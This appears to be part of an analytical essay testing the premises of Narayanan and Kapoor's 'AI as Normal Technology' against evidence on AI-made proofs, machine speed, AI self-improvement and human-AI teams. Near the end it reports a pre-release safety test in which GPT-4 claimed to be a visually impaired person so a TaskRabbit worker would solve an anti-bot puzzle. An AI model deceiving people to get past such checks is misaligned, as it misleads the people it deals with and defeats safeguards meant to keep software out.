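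A mismatch between text and code can be harder to notice. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge examined OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and found that the Lean code did not match the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a solution. If so, mathematicians who worked through the paper were not studying the proof that Lean had checked.

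The most closely checked result in the October release concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spread out. The 199-page manuscript claims that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement is only nine lines long and that someone outside OpenAI has repeated the Lean check. Other researchers are already using OpenAI's formal proofs. *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026), by a mathematician working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, builds on the Lean version of an OpenAI result "rather than on the text".

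Specialists have had more trouble with the text. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026) calls most of the manuscripts unreadable. According to news.at's *Mathematik und KI*, the number theorist Frank Calegari finds them badly written and sometimes wrong, but thinks some of the ideas are outstanding. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) used AI to read 38 of the 372 groups and extract new methods of proof. One lemma has already led to a further theorem in a separate manuscript. Xie found no new foundational theory, but did not verify the proofs and relied largely on AI to judge what was new.

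Earlier results from 2026 show that people can understand machine-made mathematics when someone explains it. After an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument. In July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when certain functions can be reversed. Others verified the counterexample within a day, and the mathematician Terence Tao wrote an explanation.

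In August Claude also proved that more than 66 per cent of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the line where the Riemann hypothesis places all of them. The previous proven figure was about 42 per cent. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that Claude's working ran to 31 million tokens, which is around 23 million words, or some 1,600 hours of reading at an ordinary pace. Mathematicians condensed the argument, and a different method later gave the same percentage.

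Other results have so far been harder to learn from. Alpöge and two colleagues, again with Claude, found Hadamard matrices of sizes that nobody had been able to construct. These are square grids of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places, so they are easy to check. Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney says that mathematicians quickly understood the Jacobian counterexample, but that there was no sign of how Claude had found the matrices. Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, complains that the ideas in AI proofs are hard to find. Both remarks appear in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026). Liu notes that four mathematicians have since analysed the structure of the matrices.

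In November, five physicists accepted that an OpenAI model had proved the mathematical existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. They had checked that about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem. In a statement quoted in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

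On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The released proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, or roughly 250,000 pages. At ten minutes a page, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 21 years to read it. By the end of the month experts were still trying to understand it.

None of these proofs is known to contain a thought that people cannot have. They are hard to understand mostly because they are long and poorly written, and people may find shorter proofs, as they often have for human theorems. This is the kind of soft limit that Boudry and colleagues compare to a swamp. It still matters when machines advance much faster than people, because the number of results that people have checked but not understood can keep growing.

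People can judge such results without understanding them because mathematicians can state exactly what they want proved, sometimes in nine lines, and trust a small program to check the proof. Few other tasks allow this. Nobody can write a formal statement that a new drug is safe for everyone who might take it, or that a company's plan is good, and have a computer confirm it.

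## What machine speed is and when it matters

Machines can now produce proofs faster than mathematicians can read them. This is in some tension with P3, the premise that few real tasks require long high-speed calculation or very fast reactions. P3 holds for much work, but a system can also be fast by doing many things at once, which Narayanan and Kapoor leave out of their argument.

### Latency, serial speed and throughput

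Latency is the time from an input to the response. Serial speed is the number of steps a system completes per second when each step needs the result of the one before. Throughput is the total work done per unit of time. Of the three, extra copies reliably improve only throughput. If an AI system takes ten minutes to review a contract, a thousand copies can review a thousand contracts in ten minutes, but a client with one contract still waits ten minutes. Extra copies also wouldn't speed up a million multiplications that each start from the previous result.

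Hardware speed is a poor measure of how fast a brain or a computer thinks. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares a neuron's peak firing rate, about 200 pulses a second, with a computer processor's 2 billion ticks a second. The processor's rate is ten million times higher, but each tick covers only a small piece of arithmetic, whereas billions of neurons work at the same time and each pulse can reach thousands of other cells. A language model writing 100 tokens a second on a chip with 2 billion ticks a second takes 20 million ticks to produce each token.

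Comparing output is more useful. In 2025 and early 2026, commercial services typically ran large language models at roughly 50 to 150 tokens a second. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so 100 tokens a second is 4,500 words a minute, about 28 times the recommended pace for spoken instruction and 19 times the average speed of silent reading. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a smaller coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which it said could write more than 1,000 tokens a second on specialised chips made by Cerebras, still far below ten million times human speed.

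Latency is less impressive, because many models write out long reasoning before they answer. A model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning at 100 tokens a second takes more than three minutes to start its answer. For a simple question, asking a colleague who knows the answer would be quicker.

### What limits a language model's speed

A model writes its tokens one at a time, because each depends on those before it, and for each token the chip has to read the active parameters from memory. If a model has 49 billion active parameters stored at one byte each, the chip must read 49 gigabytes per token. Nvidia's B200, a widely used AI chip, can read about 8,000 gigabytes a second, so a single chip could write at most about 163 tokens a second for one user, even if the arithmetic took no time and the whole model fitted in its memory.

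Engineers can divide the model among several chips, which read their parts at the same time. The chips have to combine their partial results many times for each token. If each token requires 100 exchanges of 10 millionths of a second each, the exchanges take a thousandth of a second, and the model cannot produce more than 1,000 tokens a second, however fast its memory is.

The speed a customer sees is also partly a commercial decision. Once a chip has fetched the parameters, it can use them for many users' requests together, so companies process requests in batches. Larger batches produce more tokens per second in total and make each token cheaper, but each user's tokens arrive more slowly.

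Speculative decoding gets around some of this. A small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them together, which takes roughly one fetch instead of several. This works best when the text is easy to predict. Better chips and methods like this one will probably keep raising serial speed, while human reading speed is not rising comparably.

### Measured times in coding and research

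The best-documented gains are in software, and most of the figures come from companies that sell AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test in which each new model the company develops is given code that trains a small AI system and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

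These multiples measure how fast the finished code runs, not how fast Claude worked, and Anthropic warns that they depend on how inefficient the original code was. The comparisons between models and with a person are more informative. Claude's working speed probably still contributes to the result, because the task consists of rewriting the code, timing it and trying again. When a computer can score each attempt in moments, a system that makes more attempts can find a better answer as well as finish sooner. Chess programs gained much of their strength this way.

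In another of the company's experiments, agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a problem in AI safety. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 per cent, at a cost of about $18,000. But they worked for a total of 800 hours, and two people working 40-hour weeks would have spent about 80. The agents worked in parallel and shared findings, so throughput explains at least part of their success. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

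The largest single job with a detailed public record is the translation of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that he supervised copies of Claude as they converted 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. He created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025. He thinks three engineers would have taken about a year to do the job by hand, which would make the translation with Claude about 33 times faster in elapsed time.

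Most of that gain seems to come from running many copies day and night. At the peak, 64 copies ran at once. If all of them had run throughout, they would have worked nearly 17,000 hours in total, compared with about 6,000 for three engineers in a year. They produced 690 million tokens, an average of about 726 a second, or 11 a second for each of 64 copies. A single model can write several times faster than that, so the copies must have spent much of their time reading, waiting for tools or doing nothing.

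On 4 May, the first day of changes in the project's log, the agents added almost 800,000 lines of code. None of it worked yet, and later work replaced some of it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* says that writing the code took about two days and fixing compiler errors, which stop code from running at all, took about 12 hours. The remaining time, more than eight days, went mainly on tests and cleaning up. Some tests took over a minute each, one slow search command could freeze the disk for minutes, and the machine crashed several times when it ran out of disk space.

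Bun was also an unusually favourable case. Its test suite made more than a million checks and did not depend on the language Bun was written in, so the agents could test whether the new version behaved like the old one. Even so, Sumner counts 19 known faults that the port introduced, all since fixed. When he published his account on 8 July, eight weeks after merging the new code, Anthropic's coding product was using that code, but Bun had not yet included it in a numbered public release.

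### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up part of a job makes the rest of it matter more. The usual formula is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original time that goes on the part being sped up, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole job becomes.

Suppose a job takes ten hours and an AI system does nine hours' worth of it 100 times faster. Those nine hours shrink to 5.4 minutes, but the remaining hour is unchanged, so the job takes about an hour and five minutes, which is 9.2 times faster. If the AI can do only half of the job, the job gets done about 2 times faster. Even an infinitely fast system could make the job at most 10 times faster in the first case and 2 times faster in the second.

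Checking can greatly reduce the gain. If someone spends three hours, or 30 per cent of the original time, checking the AI's nine hours of work, the whole job takes a little over four hours and the gain drops from 9.2 times to 2.4. A faster model would then hardly help, but cutting checking to 3 per cent of the original time would raise the gain to about 7 times. The obvious way to do this is to have another AI system do most of the checking, though people would then know less about what they were accepting. Anthropic has already found that human review of code is a bottleneck.

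Amdahl's formula applies to a fixed job, but people attempt different work when it takes less time. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software. The supervising engineer estimated that they would have taken a person four years, but presumably nobody would have spent that long on them. Sumner likewise says that he would never have ported Bun without AI. In such cases "years saved" is a misleading measure, even though the extra work did get done.

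### Speed with people in the process

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tests models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal document or a financial spreadsheet, and compares the results with those of experienced professionals. Experts took an average of 404 minutes per task. GPT-5 was about 90 times faster, or roughly four and a half minutes per task.

Someone still has to find out whether the work is any good, and an expert needed about 109 minutes for that. GPT-5's work was as good as the expert's or better about 39 per cent of the time. If an expert reviews each attempt and redoes the failures from scratch, the average time is

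4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

which is only 1.12 times faster than having the expert do everything. If the expert instead sends failures back to the model until one attempt passes, the average is 113.5/0.39, or about 291 minutes, and the gain is 1.39 times.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and later models should fail less often. But on the same figures, if an expert still reviewed everything, even a model whose work always passed would give a speedup of only about 3.6 times. To get much closer to 90 times, people would have to review faster or check only a sample. The estimate also assumes the reviewer catches every failure.

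METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found in a randomised trial that AI could slow people down. In early 2025 it had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent. They spent more time writing instructions, waiting for output and correcting it than the AI saved them.

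METR repeated the trial with newer tools and published an update in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 per cent less, though both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because some programmers had refused to take part rather than work without AI, and others had held back the tasks they thought it would help with most. Task times had also become difficult to measure when one person was running several agents at once.

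Later figures are higher but come from people's own estimates, which the first trial showed can be badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR survey in which technical workers estimated their gain at 1.4 to 2 times. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much. Anthropic expects the real gain was somewhat lower. Its engineers were merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

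These results suggest that large gains in the speed of individual steps have so far led to much smaller gains in people's work as a whole.

### What fast thinking cannot hurry

Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason to expect the same pattern in other fields. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Engineers improved self-driving cars through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because companies could not let the cars learn by crashing and had to extend testing gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similarly slow progress wherever knowledge requires experiments on people, from drug trials to economic policy.

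Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a similar list in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), even though he expects AI to transform the world quickly. He thinks five things limit what a very fast and capable mind can do:

- The outside world has its own pace. Cells grow and animals age no faster because a scientist thinks faster.
- Some fields lack data, and more thought cannot replace it.
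- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that nobody can predict them far ahead.
- Laws, habits and the need for consent restrict what anyone may do to other people.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Amodei nevertheless predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He thinks fast minds would gradually find ways around many of the limits, for instance by designing experiments that reveal more.

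Both views can be right. Suppose researchers spend six months designing and analysing a drug trial that follows patients for two years. If AI reduced the six months to nothing, the project would take 24 months instead of 30, making it 1.25 times as fast. But only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. If better analysis beforehand raised that to one in five, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, without any trial running faster.

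The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, disputes the self-driving car example. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* points out that some teenagers drive passably after 10 or 20 hours of practice, so learning to drive does not inherently take two decades. The cars' software needed far more experience than a person does, and a later system might need less. This is a good reply about learning to drive, but it is weaker for facts that skill cannot reveal early. Finding out what a drug does after ten years of use takes ten years, unless an earlier sign turns out to predict it.

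It therefore helps to sort tasks by what takes up their time. The last column below is a rough judgement and not a measurement.

| Task | What takes most of the time | Effect of much faster thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem in a form software can check | Thinking | Large |
| Making a program run faster | Thinking and short tests | Large, until the program nears what the hardware allows |
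| Porting a large program | Writing, then testing | Large at first, then limited by the tests |
| Testing a drug | Waiting for patients' bodies to respond | Small for each trial, larger if fewer trials fail |
| Building a power station | Construction, deliveries and permits | Small, unless machines also do the building |
| Agreeing a law or a treaty | Waiting for people to negotiate and vote | Small |
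| Becoming someone's friend | Time spent together | Almost none |

P3 fits the lower rows well but the upper rows badly. The upper rows cover work that people do mostly on computers, with results that computers can check. Such work is a minority of human activity, but it includes computer security and much of the research that produces better AI.

Throughput also matters when nobody is in a hurry. An article published by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, largely agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor but raises a concern about scale. When an employer discriminated against women in the past, someone had to decide to reject each one. Software can reject thousands at once, repeating the same mistake for all of them before anyone notices. No single rejection requires superhuman speed, so P3, as Narayanan and Kapoor defend it, does not address this danger.

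### Feedback in AI research

The most serious objection to P3 is that modest gains in speed could compound if AI helps to build better AI. Suppose a company takes six months to develop a model, and each new model lets it work 10 per cent faster on the next. Ten models would then take about 41 months instead of 60, and by the eleventh the company would be working 2.6 times as fast as at the start. But if each model is also 10 per cent harder to develop than the last, the two effects cancel out and every model still takes six months.

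*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses this comparison as a number, similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. The number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if it is above 1 and die away if it is below 1. A company could pass 1 before anyone saw progress speed up. Progress could also be very fast with the number below 1, for example because companies were buying many more chips, so fast progress does not prove that AI is driving its own improvement.

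Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI might speed up research on AI methods without limit, but they expect automation to increase gradually. They say their argument holds either way, because AI affects the world mainly through its use, which spreads slowly. The AI Futures Project replies that AI companies are also users, and that they face little regulation and have a strong incentive to adopt their latest model immediately. It doesn't expect a sudden jump either, but notes that continuous progress can still be dangerously fast.

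Cunningham and colleagues have tried to estimate where things stand. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power, and find that it depends on a product of three quantities:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort going into research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. On that scale the third quantity is about 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The second quantity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to make research at least 15 per cent more productive.

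The available evidence suggests that engineers' productivity rises by less than 15 per cent for each point a model gains. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. If AI now makes them 4 times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point has added about 9 per cent. If the multiple is nearer 2, the upper figure in METR's survey, each point has added about 4 per cent. At 15 per cent a point, engineers would now be about 9 times as productive.

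Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and two of its weaknesses bias it in opposite directions. Research output rises proportionally less than engineers' productivity, because research also depends on experiments and the chips to run them. By one estimate they cite, 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. The 9 per cent figure is also an average since early 2025, and they think the effect of each extra point has been growing, so the recent value could be close to the threshold even though the average is below it.

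They also describe how an acceleration might begin and then stall. Suppose training a model depends on two equally costly processes, and AI makes one 100 times cheaper but cannot improve the other. The total cost falls by only about half, just as speeding up half of a job can at most double its pace. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. A program that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed on that chip, however many agents work on it.

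Even a lasting acceleration might be confined to work that computers can check. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than acceleration across the whole economy. They suggest it could bring breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry while messier fields progress slowly. Medicine and lawmaking might then continue at close to their present pace while the AI systems that people have to control change much faster.

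## Whether a person with AI does better than AI alone

P2 offers some reassurance if AI systems keep improving quickly, because it implies that every gain in AI is also a gain for the people who use it. Part of the premise is true by default, because people can always match the AI by adopting its answers, as with long multiplication. The premise becomes interesting if people can do better than the AI alone. It can also fail in practice if people change the AI's correct answers.

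### When overruling the AI helps

Someone working with an AI system can beat it only if they are right in some cases where it is wrong. They may know something it doesn't, as a doctor who has examined the patient does, or they may simply make different mistakes. They also have to recognise those cases when they come up. In symbols,

accuracy of the pair = a + g − b

where a is the AI's accuracy alone, g is the share of all cases in which the person replaces a wrong answer with a right one, and b is the share in which they replace a right answer with a wrong one.

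Suppose an AI system and a person each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The AI gets 900 right, the person gets 800 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 260 questions, with the AI right on 180 and the person right on 80.

| What the person does | Right answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Always accepts the AI's answer | 900 |
| Reverses 100 of the AI's answers at random | 820 |
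| Always keeps their own answer | 800 |
| Overrules the AI in half of the disagreements, chosen at random | 850 |
| Overrules it in 60 of the 80 disagreements where they are right, and 20 of the 180 where it is right | 940 |

Overruling at random does harm because most of the AI's answers are right. The person in the last row does well by being selective.

Now suppose a new version of the AI gets 990 questions right and the person is exactly as good as before. The person knows the answer to 8 of the 10 questions the AI gets wrong. If they are as selective as they were in the last row, they will correct 6 errors and change 22 right answers to wrong ones, which leaves 974 right. Their changes now lower the score by 1.6 percentage points, whereas they raised it by four with the earlier version.

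Involving a person may still be worth it, because some mistakes are worse than others and a count of right answers doesn't reflect that. The person corrects 6 errors for every 22 right answers they spoil, so they do more good than harm if a missed error is more than about 3.7 times as bad as a false alarm. That would be true when checking for a gas leak, though probably not when sorting holiday photographs.

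### Human and engine teams in chess

Chess is the best-known case of people working with machines that were overtaking them. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. The next year, in León, Spain, Kasparov played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov, with each allowed to consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3, presumably because the computers did much of the calculating, at which Kasparov had been better. Kenneth Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a statistical study of such games, includes events held in León until 2002.

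Between 2005 and 2008, a series of online "freestyle" tournaments let people and chess programs (engines) enter in any combination. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first with three ordinary computers, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. They had learned which engine to trust in which kind of position. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good way of working could beat a strong computer alone, and also a strong player who used a machine badly. Teams generally did better than unaided engines in these tournaments because engines still evaluated some positions incorrectly, and people who knew the engines well could often tell which.

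Nobody can say exactly when teams of people and chess programs lost their advantage over programs alone. The blogger oliviahelens puts it at around 2013 in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, but adds that Kasparov was still claiming an advantage for teams in 2017. There were few later contests to settle the matter. On a forum for this kind of chess, Ozymandias (2019) could name only three sponsored tournaments worth mentioning in the previous decade, in 2010, 2014 and 2017. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the advantage has gone, writing in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that a person teamed with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it.

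People may have remained useful for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days to consider each move and the international federation allows engines. In February 2016, Tim, a contributor to an academic mailing list, cited an interview with Leonardo Ljubičić, a correspondence world champion, as evidence that people could still contribute. Players still choose the openings, compare engines and decide which lines to study longest.

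But the great majority of top-level correspondence chess games now end in draws. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with best play, so the better player has very little to gain against an opponent who also has a good engine and plenty of time. People may therefore still contribute something, but any contribution rarely changes the result.

The critique by oliviahelens treats this history as a warning. David Levy, a chess master, bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet. In 1996 he predicted that Kasparov would beat Deep Blue in all six games. Kasparov won that match 4–2 and lost the rematch a year later. People then said that chess had only needed brute force, and that what counted was the team of person and machine. The critique accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of repeating both arguments when they say that intelligence is poorly defined and that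 AI should be compared with people who use AI.

The history of chess shows that an advantage for teams can be temporary, and that experts can be wrong about how long it will last. Other work may not go the same way. Both players in a chess game see the whole board, so a grandmaster has no private information to offer an engine, whereas a solicitor knows things about her client that aren't in any document. She could tell the AI, but then her advantage would depend on how much of her knowledge she can put into words.

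### Whether speed explains the defeat

In the guide they published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor again attribute machines' dominance in chess to speed. If speed is the whole explanation, people with AI should be able to match AI alone in most work that doesn't require rapid calculation.

Speed was important to Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second. But AlphaZero, the self-taught program whose ideas grandmasters later studied, examined only about 60,000 a second in tests its developers published in 2018. It played 1,000 games against Stockfish, then among the strongest engines, which examined about 60 million positions a second, a thousand times as many. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. It evaluated positions better than Stockfish did, though it still examined far more of them than any person could.

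In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed the search altogether. They took 10 million human games, had Stockfish score every legal move in each position, and trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the roughly 15 billion scores. To play, the network scores each legal move once and picks the one with the highest score, without working through a sequence of replies. It reached a rating of 2895, around grandmaster level, against people on the website Lichess in blitz games, which last only a few minutes.

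The network did much worse against other programs, with a rating of 2299. Ruoss and colleagues think this is partly because people resign when they are losing, while programs play on and the network sometimes fails to win from a winning position. Blitz also gives people little time to calculate. The network remains weaker than Stockfish, so search still matters at the highest level of play.

Even so, the result doesn't fit Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation. A program can play at grandmaster level without any long calculation during the game, but its training depends on machine speed. Stockfish spent about a twentieth of a second on each of the 15 billion training scores, which would take a single computer around 24 years. AlphaZero learned from 44 million games against itself, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years.

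P3 therefore needs an amendment. Machines may still come to dominate a task that people can do at their own pace, if a machine can practise it quickly or learn from another machine that has. As with Go, this depends on quick and reliable scoring, which would be hard to arrange for managing a hospital.

The critique by oliviahelens gives protein structure prediction and theorem proving as two further examples of tasks where speed isn't the obstacle. According to the critique, human accuracy at predicting the shapes of proteins levelled off at about 40 per cent, and DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90. The human figure comes from research groups with computers, so AlphaFold overtook people who were already using technology. They weren't racing against the clock, but here too the machine's speed mattered in learning, because AlphaFold had learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories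 had worked out over decades, more than any biologist could study closely. Biologists now use AlphaFold, so P2 still holds for them, but mainly because they accept its predictions.

### Experiments on people working with AI

Most jobs resemble the yes-or-no questions above more than chess, because both the person and the AI make plenty of mistakes. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations.

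| Comparison | Effect (g) |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating something open-ended | +0.19 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 |

AI helped people a good deal, but a person and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The gain for creative tasks rests on only 34 of the 370 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions is unlikely to be. The last two rows matter most for P2. The combination did better than the stronger partner alone when that partner was the person, and worse when it was the AI.

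Vaccaro and colleagues suggest an explanation. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, and people who are better at a task are probably also better at noticing when the AI is wrong and should be overruled. They describe an experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 69 per cent. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and the combination 90 per cent.

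If the mistakes were unrelated, at least one partner would have been right about 88 per cent of the hotel reviews and 95 per cent of the birds. People got most of the possible benefit with the birds. With the reviews, they would have done better to accept every AI suggestion, because they were barely better than chance on their own and seem to have had little idea when to trust their own judgment.

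This is poor evidence about newer systems, since few of the experiments used generative AI. A follow-up by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI and finds much the same pattern. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 54 experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations. Excluding eight unusual experiments reduced that gap to 0.20.

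AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the follow-up, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. The loss is similar to the one in the earlier, manual analysis, so a gross error by the agents is less likely. A bigger limitation is that the follow-up includes only peer-reviewed experiments, many of which probably tested models well behind those of late 2026. A stronger model would raise the score of AI alone, and in the earlier results, human involvement lowers performance most when AI alone scores high.

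In the newer experiments, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which is an encouraging sign for P2. The earlier analysis found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily have been chance. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the newer comparison doesn't establish cause, since the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Still, it makes sense that a person does less harm by doing something the AI is bad at than by second-guessing something it is good at.

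### Medicine and research

Recent medical trials of people working with AI have had mixed results. The most successful one divided the work between radiologists and AI. In this Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, reported by Veronica Hernström and colleagues in 2025, an AI system gave each breast scan a risk score. One radiologist read most of the scans and two read the riskiest, instead of the usual two reading them all. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44 per cent fewer readings. The trial did not test AI alone, so it does not show whether radiologists with AI did better than AI would have done by itself.

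Ethan Goh and colleagues (2025) did include that comparison. They gave 92 doctors written cases and asked how they would treat the patients. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with the usual references, and took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone did about as well as the doctors who used it, which fits P2's prediction of at least a draw.

Members of the public using AI did much worse than AI alone in a study by Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026). The researchers asked 1,298 people in Britain to work out what might be wrong in a described medical case and what to do about it. When the researchers gave the cases directly to language models, the models named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time. People using the same models named one less than 35 per cent of the time, and did no better than people who used a search engine or any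 other method they chose. Many left important details out of what they told the models, and some ignored correct suggestions.

This is a problem even for the part of P2 that seemed true by default. A person who defers to the AI is guaranteed to do as well as the AI alone only if the AI receives the same information either way. The models tested alone received the researchers' full description of each case, while the models that people consulted received only what those people thought to mention. Real patients don't come with a full description, so the 95 per cent is also an unfair standard. Somebody has to notice and report the symptoms, and until a machine can do that, the person is supplying information the model needs.

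In research, the person's contribution may be knowing whether the work is good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

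Here the researchers apparently had something the agents lacked, which is the first requirement for a useful partnership. Two cases are too few to show how common that is. The assessors had also answered the same questions and may have preferred their own approach. Measuring how much the researchers' judgement adds would require a trial in which they directed the agents.

### AI systems that use tools and people

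In these comparisons so far, the person has had help from AI, while the AI has mostly worked alone. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is reasonable because they see people as special in their ability to use tools and "subsume other intelligences into our own". But AI agents also use tools, including calculators, search engines and specialised programs such as AlphaFold, and they hand parts of a job to other AI agents. They can also get help from people. In a safety test before the release of GPT-4 in 2023, researchers had the model deal with a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. The model claimed to be a person with poor eyesight, and the worker then solved a puzzle designed to keep out software.

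oliviahelens says that P2 is therefore approximately "true by construction". It makes people with AI the unit of comparison, so any improvement in AI counts as an improvement in people. By the same method one could make AI with hired people the unit, and conclude that there is no useful sense in which people are more intelligent than AI acting with the help of people. Both statements can be true together, so neither can show that people will stay ahead.

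Suppose one architect uses an AI agent to draw up plans, while another is hired by an AI agent to check plans it has drawn up. The two arrangements combine the same abilities and might produce equally good buildings, but they differ in who decides what to build and who can dismiss whom. P2 was meant to show that AI won't be more capable than people who use it, but once people and AI can use each other, they differ in authority rather than capability.

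The symmetry isn't perfect at present. An agent has to put its request to a hired person into words and depends on what they report back, much as Bean's participants did with AI. AI systems also have trouble using each other's abilities well, and the teams of agents described earlier did worse than their best member. People have long experience of managing other people, and contracts and courts to support them. Better agents or different laws could reduce these advantages.

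The AI Futures Project's reply mocks P2 by citing a 2017 spoof paper on the impossibility of machines larger than people. The spoof argues that size is hard to define, since a long thin snake might or might not be larger than a person, and a person standing on a train is in some sense larger than either alone. Yet everyone agrees that a jumbo jet is larger than a person. The AI Futures Project thinks intelligence is similar. It may be pointless to ask whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but he was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, and some future AI could be that far beyond people.

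The spoof works well against the claim that superintelligence is meaningless, but less well against P2 as an argument about control. A train is far larger and stronger than its driver, and nobody worries about this as long as the driver can work the brakes. Narayanan and Kapoor need only show that people will be in the position of the driver, rather than that of a person standing on the roof, who is the same size as the driver but controls nothing.

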